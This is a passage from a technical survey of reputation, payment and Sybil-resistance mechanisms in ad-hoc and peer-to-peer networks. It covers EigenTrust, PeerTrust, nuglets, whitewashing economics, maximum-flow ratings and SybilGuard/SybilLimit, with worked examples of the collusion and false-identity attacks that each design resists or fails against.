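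Anantvalee and Wu readmit nodes in stages and evaluate them again at the end. Their system classifies a node as cooperative if its rating, an estimate of the share of packets it forwards, is at least 0.4, and as selfish if the rating is below 0.1. If the rating is in between, the observer asks its neighbours for their ratings and then watches the node for another 25 seconds before it imposes a mild punishment. A selfish node goes through the following stages:

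| Stage | Duration | Share of its route requests that others serve |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | 150 seconds | None |
| First step back | 50 seconds | 25% |
| Second step back | 50 seconds | 50% |
| Third step back | 50 seconds | 75% |

After full exclusion, other nodes also start to send packets through the node again, so they can observe its behavior. If the node's rating is still below 0.1 after the last stage, it returns to full exclusion. The fourth time the system finds the node selfish, exclusion becomes permanent.

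The node moves through these stages however it behaves, so if it keeps dropping everything, a quarter of its requests are still served on average over the 300 seconds. The permanent blacklist eventually stops this, but it can hardly have affected the 1,000-second simulations, because even a node that dropped everything from the start would not be blacklisted until about 900 seconds.

A node can also exploit the two thresholds by choosing how many packets to drop. In another test, Anantvalee and Wu included nodes that dropped 75% of packets to stay between the thresholds. These nodes got more of their own packets delivered than fully selfish nodes, but fewer than cooperative ones. But a node that drops slightly less than 60% counts as cooperative and receives full service.

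### Paying for forwarding

Payment schemes aim to make forwarding worthwhile without rating nodes. *Nuglets* (Buttyán and Hubaux, 2001) describes two ways to pay relays in a currency called nuglets. In the first, the source puts nuglets into each packet and every relay takes some out. In the second, each relay buys the packet from the previous node and sells it to the next for a higher price, so the destination pays in the end. *Cashflow* notes that in the first version, nuglets can be lost along with a packet.

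Their 2002 design replaces the coins with a nuglet counter in each device. To send its own packet through an estimated *N* relays, a node must have at least *N* nuglets, and sending the packet lowers its counter by *N*. The counter rises by one for each packet the node forwards.

Suppose a node has enough battery for 100,000 transmissions, starts with 100 nuglets, and needs five relays for each of its own packets. Without the counter, it could use the entire battery for its own packets and forward nothing. With the counter, even a selfish node can send at most 16,683 of its own packets, and to send that many it must forward 83,317 packets for others.

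Buttyán and Hubaux simulated four forwarding policies for such a node. All four stopped forwarding once the node had earned enough nuglets to use the rest of its battery for its own packets, so the incentive to forward disappears towards the end of a battery's life. Before that point, three of the policies forwarded less when the node already had plenty of nuglets. The fourth forwarded every packet and did best, because it built up a reserve of nuglets for times when few packets arrived to be forwarded.

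Because nodes do not judge one another, payment avoids false accusations and dishonest reports about third parties. The counter also discourages users from sending large amounts of data to distant destinations, which would cost them many nuglets. But the counter has to be secure, since an owner who could change it would never need to forward anything. Buttyán and Hubaux therefore require a tamper-resistant module in every device, similar to a phone's SIM card. A few trusted manufacturers would make these modules and certify their keys. The system must also confirm that a node forwarded a packet before paying the node, a problem it shares with the watchdog.

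A reputation system doesn't need protected hardware for its ratings, because other nodes store B's ratings and B cannot change them. It still needs a reliable way to identify B.

Sprite (Zhong, Chen and Yang, 2003) removes the need for tamper-proof hardware by keeping accounts on a central server. Each node keeps a receipt for every message it receives and submits its receipts when it next has a fast connection. The server charges the sender and pays the relays. It counts a message as forwarded by a relay only if the next node submits a valid receipt. Charging the sender also discourages attackers from flooding a destination with messages. Zhong and colleagues say that the system gives nodes an incentive to report honestly and that nodes cooperate unless their resources are extremely low. Sprite's main drawback is that it depends on a central service that every node trusts and can reach from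 time to time, so it can't be used in a network that is permanently cut off.

Both schemes can also disadvantage nodes because of where they are. Hu notes that nodes at the edge of a network have fewer opportunities to earn. In Buttyán and Hubaux's model, if the node in the example receives only three packets to forward for each one it wants to send, it can send at most about 60% of its own packets, even if it forwards everything it receives. A reputation system that rates the share of packets forwarded would not penalise this node, because it never refused to forward.

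Giving such a node credit would help, but someone bears the loss if it never repays. *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments* (Chen and Golab, 2026) observes that decentralised payment systems usually tie credit to users' deposited collateral, so users have to lock up more money as they make more transactions. Reputation systems for ad-hoc networks typically give credit without collateral. Nodes serve a newcomer before it has forwarded anything, and the most it can take is the service it receives before they detect and exclude it.

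## EigenTrust and network-wide ratings in file sharing

A node in an ad-hoc network relies on its current neighbours, but a file-sharing peer downloads from whoever has the file it wants, which may be a different stranger each time. In *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues measured how often the same peers meet again on BitTorrent, where the peers exchanging a particular file are called a swarm. They followed 55,523 swarms in August 2007. Even assuming that peers never leave a swarm, more than 91.5% of the pairs that met in one swarm did not meet in any other that month. If peers stay for only eight hours, fewer than 1% of pairs meet again.

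First-hand evidence is therefore of little use in such a network. By the time a peer learns that a source serves false files, it will probably never need that source again. Other peers could use the information, but most have never dealt with the peer that has it. Piatek and colleagues found that 97% of peers were nevertheless connected directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular peers. Their protocol passes information through at most one intermediary. EigenTrust, an earlier and better-known algorithm, follows such connections through the whole network and calculates a single rating for each peer, which all the others can use.

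### From local scores to one rating per peer

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes an algorithm meant to reduce the number of false files that peers download. The algorithm rates peers instead of files because a malicious peer can produce any number of new false files.

The calculation starts with first-hand evidence. Peer *i* counts its satisfactory and unsatisfactory downloads from each peer *j*, and the difference is its local score:

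*s*ᵢⱼ = satisfactory downloads − unsatisfactory downloads

Peer *i* then replaces negative scores with zero and divides each score by the total:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0)

If peer 2 gives peer 1 a local score of 9 and peer 3 a local score of 1, the normalised scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The normalised scores that each peer gives add up to 1, so a liar cannot gain influence by claiming thousands of good downloads from an accomplice.

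Next, peer *i* asks the peers it trusts for their scores and weights each answer by its own score for the peer that gave it. Its opinion of peer *k* becomes

*t*ᵢₖ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ*c*ⱼₖ

This step assumes that peers that provide good files also report honestly. EigenTrust therefore uses one number as both a reputation rating and a trust rating, which Buchegger and Le Boudec keep separate.

Peer *i* can widen its view by also asking its friends' friends, then their friends, and so on. After enough rounds, all peers normally arrive at the same list of ratings. If *C* is the matrix of normalised scores and *t* is the list of ratings, each round replaces *t* with *C*ᵀ*t*. The list settles at the principal left eigenvector of *C*, which gives the algorithm its name. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the ratings stopped changing noticeably in fewer than ten rounds.

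Kamvar and colleagues also explain the ratings as the result of a random walk. A program moves from peer to peer, going from *i* to *j* with probability *c*ᵢⱼ, and a peer's rating is the share of time the program spends there. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, similarly models a person who follows links at random.

### How a closed group collects trust

The random walk has a weakness when a group of peers trusts only its own members. Suppose a network has four peers with these normalised scores:

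| Scores given by | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 | Peer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Peer 2 | 0.9 | – | 0.1 | 0 |
| Peer 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Peer 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The walk moves back and forth between peers 1 and 2, but each time it leaves peer 2, it has a 10% chance of going to peer 3. From there it can only alternate between peers 3 and 4. If all four ratings start at 0.25, peers 1 and 2 together hold 0.45 after two rounds and 0.17 after twenty. Eventually they hold nothing and peers 3 and 4 hold 0.5 each, so a small amount of trust from one outsider is enough to give the closed pair all the trust in the network.

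EigenTrust prevents this with pre-trusted peers, such as those run by the network's designers. In each round, a fraction *a* of all trust goes directly to them:

*t*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *a*p

Here *p* gives each pre-trusted peer a weight, and the weights sum to 1. A peer that has no positive score for anyone uses *p* in place of its own ratings. At each step of the random walk, the program now jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability *a*.

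If peer 1 is the only pre-trusted peer and *a* is 0.2, the final ratings satisfy four equations:

*t*₁ = 0.8 × 0.9*t*₂ + 0.2

*t*₂ = 0.8*t*₁

*t*₃ = 0.8 × (0.1*t*₂ + *t*₄)

*t*₄ = 0.8*t*₃

The solution is about 0.47, 0.38, 0.08 and 0.07. The walk still enters the closed pair, in about 3% of steps, but it now has a 20% chance of leaving at each step. It therefore stays for five steps on average and spends about 15% of its time there.

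A closed group without pre-trusted members receives (1 − *a*)/*a* times the trust that outsiders place in it directly. In the example, peer 2 gives peer 3 a tenth of its rating of 0.38, and four times this amount is again 15%. If no outsider trusted the group, its members would all have ratings of zero. Raising *a* to 0.5 would reduce the pair's share to about 3%, but would also make every rating depend more on the pre-trusted peers' opinions.

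### Storing and using the ratings

A peer that stored its own rating could report a better one, so EigenTrust has several other peers, called score managers, calculate and store each rating. A distributed hash table assigns the score managers by converting the peer's identifier into several positions in an abstract space and selecting the peers that cover those positions. A peer can't choose its own position, so it can't arrange to manage its own rating. Anyone who wants the rating asks all the score managers and accepts the majority answer.

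A majority vote among score managers protects a peer's rating only if malicious peers are fairly rare or each peer has many score managers. With three randomly assigned managers per peer, malicious peers would hold the majority for about 10% of ratings if they made up 20% of the network, and for about 35% if they made up 40%. Kamvar and colleagues concede that a collective with more than 40% of the network's peers could influence the ratings.

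In a simulation with 20 good peers, always downloading from the highest-rated peer that had the file overloaded one of them. Its high rating brought it more downloads, which raised its rating further, until it was on course to serve nearly every request it could answer. A different peer became dominant in each run, so early luck probably mattered more than quality of service.

Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose among sources at random, with probabilities proportional to their ratings. They reserve a 10% chance for peers with a rating of zero so that newcomers can build a record, although an attacker with many false identities can exploit this. Under this rule, the same peer served 8% of downloads, compared with an equal share of 5%. The rule was as effective against false files as always choosing the highest-rated peer.

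A peer can also combine the network-wide rating with its own local scores. This lets it avoid a source that has served it badly but serves everyone else well.

### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network similar to Gnutella. The standard version had 60 ordinary good peers, three pre-trusted peers and 42 malicious ones, though these numbers varied between tests. The malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected peers to receive as many search requests as possible. Good peers served a false file by mistake 5% of the time. A peer that received a false file tried other sources until it had a good copy. They compared the results with those of a network where peers chose sources at random.

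Lone malicious peers always served false files and gave good scores to any other malicious peers they met. In a second test, the malicious peers knew one another from the start and formed a chain in which each gave all its trust to the next. This collective did little better than the lone peers. With 40% of peers malicious, about 87% of downloads were false when peers chose download sources at random, and about 10% were false with EigenTrust. Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining false downloads to good peers' mistakes. Without pre-trusted peers, however, forming a collective greatly increased the malicious peers' ratings.

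In the paper's simulations, EigenTrust works even when 70% of peers belong to a malicious collective. The simulations assume that the score managers calculate every rating correctly, which a collective of that size could prevent. The 70% figure therefore applies to the formula but not to the complete system.

Camouflage, in which malicious peers served some genuine files to earn good scores, was more effective. In a network of 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the malicious peers did the most damage when half their files were genuine, and 28% of downloads were then false. Kamvar and colleagues argue that this strategy puts a heavy burden on the attackers, because they have to store and distribute the files they want to suppress. Once more than 20% of their files were genuine, each further increase added more genuine uploads than false downloads. When peers chose download sources at random,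 the attackers could do a great deal of damage while serving very few genuine files.

Kamvar and colleagues expect peers that serve mostly false files to eventually lose their good scores. But a peer that serves false files 40% of the time gains 0.2 points per upload on average, so its local scores tend to rise as it keeps uploading.

In the last group of attackers, some acted as spies, which served only genuine files and gave all their trust to partners that served only false ones. Downloaders have no reason to lower a spy's score, so the spies can support their partners indefinitely. With 500 genuine uploads, this strategy produced about 5,000 false downloads, compared with about 2,500 for camouflage. Kamvar and colleagues conclude that spying would probably be an attacker's best choice. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network with spies had 40 malicious peers and the one with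 camouflage had 20. In the test with spies, a group of 40 malicious peers that included no spies caused almost as many false downloads as the mixed groups. EigenTrust did better than random choice against every mixture.

The spies exploit the assumption that a peer with good files gives honest reports. A separate rating for the honesty of reports might expose them, since they praise peers that others rate poorly.

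EigenTrust does not address rare but serious harm. A peer that sends a virus with every hundredth upload still gains 98 points per hundred uploads. Kamvar and colleagues consider the algorithm useful in networks for sharing music and similar files, but not in networks for sharing programs.

### Pre-trusted peers and missing negative evidence

EigenTrust works only if someone can choose pre-trusted peers that are honest and stay honest. If peer 3 in the example were also pre-trusted, with half the weight, peers 3 and 4 would together have 58% of all trust instead of 15%. Kamvar and colleagues therefore recommend choosing very few pre-trusted peers, but each then has more influence.

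The formula also cannot distinguish a malicious group from an honest one that keeps to itself. If peers 3 and 4 collected rare folk music and downloaded only from each other, their ratings would still be 0.08 and 0.07. Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues (2012) found in *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack* that EigenTrust is vulnerable both to this kind of community structure and to a targeted attack. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) call the dependence on pre-trusted agents a major drawback, because it rewards them and penalises everyone else. They also note that researchers often use EigenTrust as a benchmark, and later work on language-model agents has used it as one too.

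Normalisation also discards information. If peer *i* has had twenty bad downloads from one peer and has never downloaded from another, both get a score of zero. A known cheat therefore looks like a newcomer and can benefit from the 10% reserve. The scores are also relative, so if peer *i* has dealt with only two peers and gives each 0.5, both may be excellent or both mediocre.

Evidence from a real network is less favourable than the simulations. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* applied EigenTrust to a complete month of Maze's file-transfer records and found that colluding users were hard to detect. Novotný and Zavoral, in *Resistance of Trust Management Systems Against Malicious Collectives*, point out that researchers usually test such systems only against simple strategies. They simulated five systems against a wider range of strategies, and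 most of the traditional systems were vulnerable.

### Keeping only complaints

An earlier design does the opposite of EigenTrust and stores only negative evidence. Aberer and Despotovic (2001), in *Managing Trust in a Peer-2-Peer Information System*, assume most peers are honest, so only dishonest transactions are worth recording. A peer that has been cheated files a complaint, and the cheater files one in return to hide what it did. Nobody else can tell from a single incident which of them is lying, but a peer that keeps cheating becomes involved in many more disputes than any of its victims.

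A peer's rating is the number of complaints it has received multiplied by the number it has filed, and a higher rating is worse. If both sides of every dispute file a complaint, a peer that has cheated ten others has a rating of 10 × 10 = 100, while a victim with no other disputes has a rating of 1.

Honest peers also collect complaints when there are many cheaters. Suppose 32 of 128 peers each cheat in a quarter of their transactions, and both sides always complain. After 100 transactions, an honest peer has been in about six disputes and has a rating of about 40, while a cheater has been in about 30 and has a rating of almost 900. The cut-off therefore has to depend on how common complaints are. Under Aberer and Despotovic's rule, a peer is trustworthy if the square root of its rating is no more than 4 plus half the average level of complaints. In this example, the limit is about 10 disputes.

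Other peers store several copies of each complaint, indexed under both the accuser and the accused. A peer that needs a rating requests these copies repeatedly and takes the majority verdict. If the vote is close, it checks the ratings of the peers that supplied the copies and ignores copies from peers it does not trust.

Aberer and Despotovic tested this with 128 peers, of which up to 32 were cheaters. Four honest peers each assessed 100 others. The results with 32 cheaters and the best settings for each case were as follows:

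| | All cheat 25% of the time | Cheating rates from 100% down to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters identified | 137 | 55 |
| Cheaters left undecided | 3 | 3 |
| Cheaters judged honest | 0 | 30 |
| Honest peers judged honest | 243 | 304 |
| Honest peers left undecided | 9 | 8 |
| Honest peers judged cheaters | 8 | 0 |

The scheme worked well when cheaters were easy to tell from honest peers. When cheating rates varied, it missed about a third of the cheaters. According to Aberer and Despotovic, most of the ones it missed cheated rarely.

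The multiplication also lets a cheater escape detection by never filing complaints. Its rating is then zero, so it counts as trustworthy however many complaints it receives. The scheme therefore catches only cheaters that file complaints against their victims.

### Weighting reports by credibility and context

In *PeerTrust* (2004), Xiong and Liu criticise the complaint scheme for being very sensitive to the mix of peers in a community, and EigenTrust for needing pre-trusted peers that may not exist. They also object to rating peers by subtracting bad transactions from good ones, as eBay did and EigenTrust's local scores do. A peer that cheats in 25 of 100 transactions then scores 50, while one that behaves perfectly in 10 scores only 10.

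PeerTrust instead rates each peer by a weighted average of the feedback on its recent transactions. After each transaction, the two peers rate each other, and the system converts the result to a number from 0 to 1. The weights depend on the credibility of the peer that gave the feedback and on context such as the size of the transaction. Larger transactions can count for more, as in Jøsang and Ismail's system. The system can also add a bonus for peers that submit feedback, although this rewards frequent reporting whether or not the reports are honest.

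Xiong and Liu test two measures of a reporter's credibility. One uses the reporter's own rating and resembles EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers. Like EigenTrust, it assumes that peers that behave well also report honestly, which Xiong and Liu acknowledge is not always true.

The other measure compares opinions. To judge reporter *v*, peer *w* looks at all the peers that both have dealt with and calculates

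similarity = 1 − √(average squared difference between their ratings)

Suppose *w* has given one peer an average rating of 1 and another 0. If *v* gave them 0.8 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.8, so *w* gives *v*'s reports a lot of weight. A liar that gave them 0 and 1 has a similarity of 0, and *w* ignores its reports. Unlike the deviation test, this measure can also help when *w* doesn't know the peer being rated, because it compares *w*'s and *v*'s ratings of other peers.

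Xiong and Liu simulated 128 peers, a quarter of them malicious by default. The malicious peers cheated and gave false feedback, and in some tests they also colluded by carrying out fake transactions and praising one another. Good peers chose the highest-rated peer that responded to their request. The two measures compared with a plain average as follows:

| Method | No collusion | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
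| Plain average of feedback | Rating errors grow with the share of malicious peers | No transactions succeed |
| Weighted by the reporter's rating | Accurate until malicious peers are the majority, then completely wrong | No transactions succeed |
| Weighted by similarity | Accurate even with many malicious peers | Still much better than having no ratings |

When malicious peers colluded, the plain average and the reporter's own rating were worse than having no ratings, because good peers sought out the colluders. Without collusion, the plain average gave inaccurate ratings but still led to successful transactions almost every time, because it usually ranked good peers above bad ones and choosing a partner requires only the right order.

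PeerTrust also reacts faster to peers that turn bad. It calculates one rating from a peer's last 100 transactions and another from the last 20, and uses the second if it is far enough below the first. If all its partners are equally credible, a peer with a perfect record that cheats ten times in a row drops to 0.5 instead of 0.9. Xiong and Liu tested this feature without false feedback, so they did not measure how well it works when liars report a sudden decline that did not happen.

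The similarity measure requires peers to have partners in common, and in the simulation they had many. If each of 128 peers has 100 transactions with random partners, any two peers will have dealt with nearly 40 of the same ones. Xiong and Liu report that the number of peers did not affect accuracy. But in a network the size of BitTorrent, where Piatek and colleagues observed more than 14 million peers, two strangers may have only a few very popular partners in common. A liar could then earn a high similarity score by rating those few peers honestly and lying about everyone else.

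## False identities and fresh starts

Reputation systems rate names, such as network addresses or cryptographic keys, so these identities must be permanent and unique, as Stannat (2020) writes in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms in P2P Networks*. If identities are not permanent, B can drop packets until its neighbours exclude it and then return as a stranger, which is called whitewashing. If they are not unique, B can mount a Sybil attack by posing as several nodes at once and having them praise one another or accuse A.

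The systems described so far are open to both false identities and fresh starts. A stranger's Beta rating reaches the misbehaviour threshold of 0.75 only when the stranger drops a second packet, so a node that changes its name after dropping one packet from each neighbour is never excluded. LARS spreads a warning once *m* neighbours have signed it, so an attacker with *m* identities in one neighbourhood can provide all the signatures for a false warning.

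### Why one party can appear as many

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether the members of a network without a central authority can tell that two names belong to different parties. He assumed conditions that favor the defenders: every message arrives within a fixed time, nobody can block anyone else's messages, and everyone can use public-key cryptography. A member can use a hash of its public key as a name that lasts for years and that nobody else can forge. But one computer can generate thousands of keys, so two different keys may have the same owner.

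Without a trusted agency, S can test new identities itself or let identities it has already accepted vouch for them. Each test must be a task that one party could not do twice at the same time. S can ask each identity to reply within a short interval, store a large amount of incompressible data, or solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. The weakest honest member must be able to pass, so an attacker with 50 times that member's resources can pass as 50 members.

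S also has to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to pass the test under one name after another. If the test measures storage, S can instead keep checking that every identity still holds its data, but the test data would take up most of each honest member's storage.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose S accepts any identity that ten accepted identities vouch for. Ten colluding attackers, or one with eleven times the minimum resources, can then vouch for as many false identities as they like. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can divide the honest members into groups of ten and present a different identity to each group in turn. In a network of 1,000 honest members, this produces 100 false identities, each with ten honest vouchers. A system designed to work while up to a third of its identities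 are faulty would then tolerate only about one attacker per 300 participants.

Douceur concludes that members can establish distinct identities by themselves only if they all have nearly the same resources, they all test every identity simultaneously, and any identity accepted on the word of others must have more vouchers than there are faulty members in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

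The alternative is an authority that certifies identities, and some systems depend on one implicitly. The storage system CFS derives each node's name partly from its Internet address, so it relies on the organisation that allocates addresses. Douceur warns that an unrelated change, such as a privacy feature that lets computers choose part of their own address, can remove this protection. The authority must also make sure that nobody registers twice, which is the hardest step in certification. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half the papers on the subject either propose certification or state the problem without solving it.

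Douceur's argument rules out a guarantee that every identity has a different owner. Tests can still help, because an attacker with limited resources can obtain only a limited number of identities. Whether that limit gives enough protection depends on how much the attacker can gain from each identity.

### What newcomers pay when names are cheap

Whitewashing is a problem even if each party uses only one name at a time. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study it with a repeated game that pairs players at random in each period. Each player gains 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player that cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the complete and accurate history of every name, so the model isolates the effect of changing names from that of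 false reports.

If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate as long as players punish anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer, so players have to treat newcomers worse than members in good standing.

Friedman and Resnick call their solution "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established members, who cheat them with probability *q*. How large *q* must be follows from a short calculation for a large population that makes almost no mistakes:

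1. A newcomer meets an established member with probability 1 − α. Being cheated costs it 2, because it loses 1 instead of gaining 1. Its expected cost is 2(1 − α)*q*.
2. An established member meets a newcomer with probability α and gains an extra 1 by cheating it. Its expected gain is α*q*.
3. A period as an established member is therefore worth (2 − α)*q* more than a period as a newcomer.
4. An established member that cheats another gains 1 now. If it is still in the game in the next period, which has probability 1 − α, it has to start again as a newcomer and loses the difference.

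Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

(1 − α)(2 − α)*q* ≥ 1

If α is 0.1, players stay for ten periods on average and *q* must be at least 0.585. A newcomer's expected payoff is then about −0.05 in its first period and 1.06 in each later one. Across all players, the average payoff per period falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of about 5%. If α is 0.2, the loss is 11%. Newcomers bear this loss even if they are honest.

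A gentler rule would trust newcomers until somebody cheats and then have everyone stop cooperating for good. This would deter cheating, but a single accident, such as a mistyped key, would end cooperation for the whole community. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than dues. Some newcomers may be cheats under new names, so starting again has to carry a penalty, and the least wasteful penalty is a transfer of value from newcomers to established members.

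A similar calculation applies to ad-hoc networks. In the earlier example, a node gains 4 per round from service and loses 1 by forwarding for others, and a node that never forwards is expelled after 27 rounds. If newcomers only wait for service, the wait must last 9 rounds to make repeated whitewashing unprofitable for a patient node. If they relay packets for others during the wait, 7 rounds are enough. An honest newcomer gives up about the same amount either way (27 units by waiting, 28 by relaying), but relaying also benefits the other nodes.

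An entry fee could replace the dues, and the money isn't wasted if the system shares it among its members. But a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may keep out honest people with less money.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single pseudonym for each community, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. In their analogy, a user writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. An intermediary checks that this person has not requested a pseudonym before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The user can now prove that the pseudonym is certified, but the intermediary doesn't know what it is. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same electronically. The user should wait a random time before using the pseudonym, because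 the intermediary could otherwise guess the owner from the timing.

With these identifiers, members can trust newcomers again and distrust only people who refuse to use one. But the intermediary must be able to tell people apart, which makes it the kind of central authority that Douceur considers necessary. Software agents add another difficulty because one owner can run any number of them.

### Which ratings false identities can manipulate

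Whether extra identities improve an attacker's rating depends on how the system calculates ratings. Suppose the system represents the network as a graph, where the weight of the link from A to B shows how much A trusts B. A reputation function uses this graph to rate each node.

A function is symmetric if its ratings depend only on the pattern of links and not on which node is which. If two nodes swap names, their ratings swap too. PageRank is symmetric. A function is asymmetric if it gives particular nodes a special role, for example by measuring all trust relative to S. EigenTrust is asymmetric because of its pre-trusted peers.

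Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric function can prevent attackers from improving their rank with false identities, except trivial functions that never rank one node above another.

In the proof, an attacker copies the entire network. Suppose the network consists of A, B and M, and M has a lower rating than A. M creates three false identities, A′, B′ and M′, and links them to one another in the same way as the originals. Swapping every node with its copy leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give A′ the same rating as A. M therefore controls an identity rated as highly as A, although no honest node trusts it.

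Copying a large network would take many identities, but an attacker may need far fewer. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even if an attacker can add only one identity.

Asymmetry is necessary to resist false identities, but it is not sufficient. EigenTrust favors pre-trusted peers, yet a peer M can still raise its own rating by creating one false identity and having the two give all their trust to each other. If a fifth of all trust goes to the pre-trusted peers in each round, M's rating is 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times what it would be if none of the trust M gave to others came back.

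### Measuring trust as a flow

One asymmetric method that limits the value of false identities treats trust like water in a network of pipes. The weight of each link is the pipe's capacity, and S rates another node by the largest flow that can reach it from S. Suppose the links have these capacities:

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| S to A | 5 |
| S to B | 3 |
| A to C | 3 |
| B to C | 3 |
| A to M | 2 |

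C receives 3 units through A and 3 through B, so its rating is 6. M can be reached only through A and has a rating of 2.

M now creates 100 false identities and connects them to itself and to one another with links of capacity 1,000. Any flow from S to one of them still has to pass through the link from A to M, so none can have a rating above 2. In general, the maximum flow to a node equals the smallest total capacity of links whose removal would cut it off from S. Removing the link from A to M cuts off M and all its false identities, whatever the capacity of the links among them. M can raise its rating only by persuading an honest node to trust it more. If B gave M a link of capacity 1, M's rating would rise to 3.

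This limits the rating of each identity but not what M's identities can obtain together. If S does a favour for every node with a rating of 2, M can collect one under each identity. S can prevent this by calculating a single flow to all the nodes that ask, so that M's identities must share the 2 units.

Post, Shah and Mislove apply maximum flow to online marketplaces in a system called Bazaar. It calculates ratings over the network of past successful transactions, so an attacker whose accounts trade only with one another creates links among those accounts but none to its intended victims.

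M can still improve its rank by lowering someone else's rating. Suppose S trusts M with capacity 3 and C with capacity 2, and M trusts C with capacity 3. C's rating is 5 and M's is 3. M then splits into two unlinked identities. The first keeps the incoming link from S, and the second keeps the outgoing link to C. The flow through M no longer reaches C, so C's rating falls to 2 and M's first identity, still rated 3, ranks above it.

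Loiseau therefore distinguishes between preventing attackers from raising their own rating with false identities and preventing them from improving their rank. Maximum flow does only the first, while a function called PathRank does both. PathRank rates each node by its shortest path from S, where a link with more trust counts as shorter. If C's shortest path runs through M, then C is already further from S than M is. M can push C down by breaking this path, but this does not improve M's own rank.

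Such ratings have their own drawbacks. Each node measures trust from its own position, so the nodes can't all share a single rating. Traupman notes in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that maximum flows also take a lot of computation. And an honest newcomer that only one node trusts gets the same low rating as M, so the protection again puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

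A social network can also help S decide which identities to accept. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) assumes that an attacker can create any number of identities but can persuade only a few honest people to form a relationship with one of them. The network then has an honest region and a false region, joined by only a few links, called attack links. The method also requires the honest region to be well connected, so that someone following links at random is soon about equally likely to be anywhere in it.

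SybilGuard works as follows:

1. Each node randomly pairs its incoming links with its outgoing links and keeps the pairing. A route that arrives on a particular link therefore always leaves on the same one.
2. Each node sends out a route of *w* steps along each of its links. The nodes on the route record the key of the node that started it.
3. To check P, S looks for places where its own routes cross P's. If at least half of S's routes cross one of P's, S accepts P.

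Two honest nodes will very probably accept each other if their routes are long enough, because their routes pass through the same region. A false identity's route has to cross an attack link before it can meet an honest one. Because the pairings are fixed, the node on the honest side of that link records only one key for each step at which a route can arrive. Each attack link can therefore bring in at most *w* false identities, however many the attacker creates.

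The routes need to be long, and their length grows roughly with √*n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of nodes. In a network of a million nodes, SybilGuard may accept about 2,000 false identities per attack link, so an attacker with 50 links could introduce about 100,000.

In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues reduce the number of false identities accepted per attack link by using many short routes and comparing only the last link of each. The number then grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. In a network of a million nodes it is about 10 to 30, so 50 attack links would let in about 500 to 1,500 false identities.

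Later evidence casts doubt on the assumption that attackers have few links to honest people. Users of online social networks often accept requests from strangers, and false accounts identified by researchers had an average of about 150 links each to honest users. Even at 10 accepted identities per link, SybilLimit's limit would then be 1,500 for every existing false account, so it would not guarantee that any were rejected. The assumption is more plausible for relationships that people form in person, but members of a file-sharing network may have no such relationships with one another.

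The honest regions of real networks also tend to be less well connected than the method requires. SybilGuard, SybilLimit and similar methods in effect look for a close-knit community around a trusted node. If a social network has several distinct communities, honest people outside the trusted node's community can look much like false identities. An attacker can also concentrate its links on the community it wants to enter. In response, *Sok* (Alvisi, Clement and Panconesi, 2013) proposes a more modest goal, in which each node identifies a trustworthy region around itself rather than trying to classify the whole network.

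### Attacks on each link of the chain

False identities can support almost every other attack on a reputation system. These attacks fall into five broad classes:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Link it attacks | Known defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Invents praise for itself | Sharing | Flow-based ratings; proof that a transaction took place |
| Whitewashing | Escapes a bad record under a new name, or behaves well until its rating recovers | Rating | Dues, fees or one identity per person; longer histories |
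| Slander | Falsely accuses others | Sharing | First-hand evidence; deviation test; separate trust ratings |
| Orchestrated attack | Combines several members with different roles | Several links at once | Comparison of reporters' opinions; no complete defence |
| Denial of service | Stops the system from calculating or delivering ratings | Rating and sharing | Several copies of each rating on different machines |

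Several of these defences fail if the attacker can create identities freely. For example, if each EigenTrust rating has three score managers, an attacker that adds as many identities as there are honest peers will control a majority of the managers for half of all ratings. Coordinated attacks such as the one with spies also become easier, because a party that owns all the attacking peers doesn't have to persuade anyone to take the unprofitable role.

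## Reputation in networks that people used

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, in which the researcher decides how nodes move, how radios behave and what attackers do. The designer of a network that people use controls none of this, and any user can install different software.

### What the simulations left out

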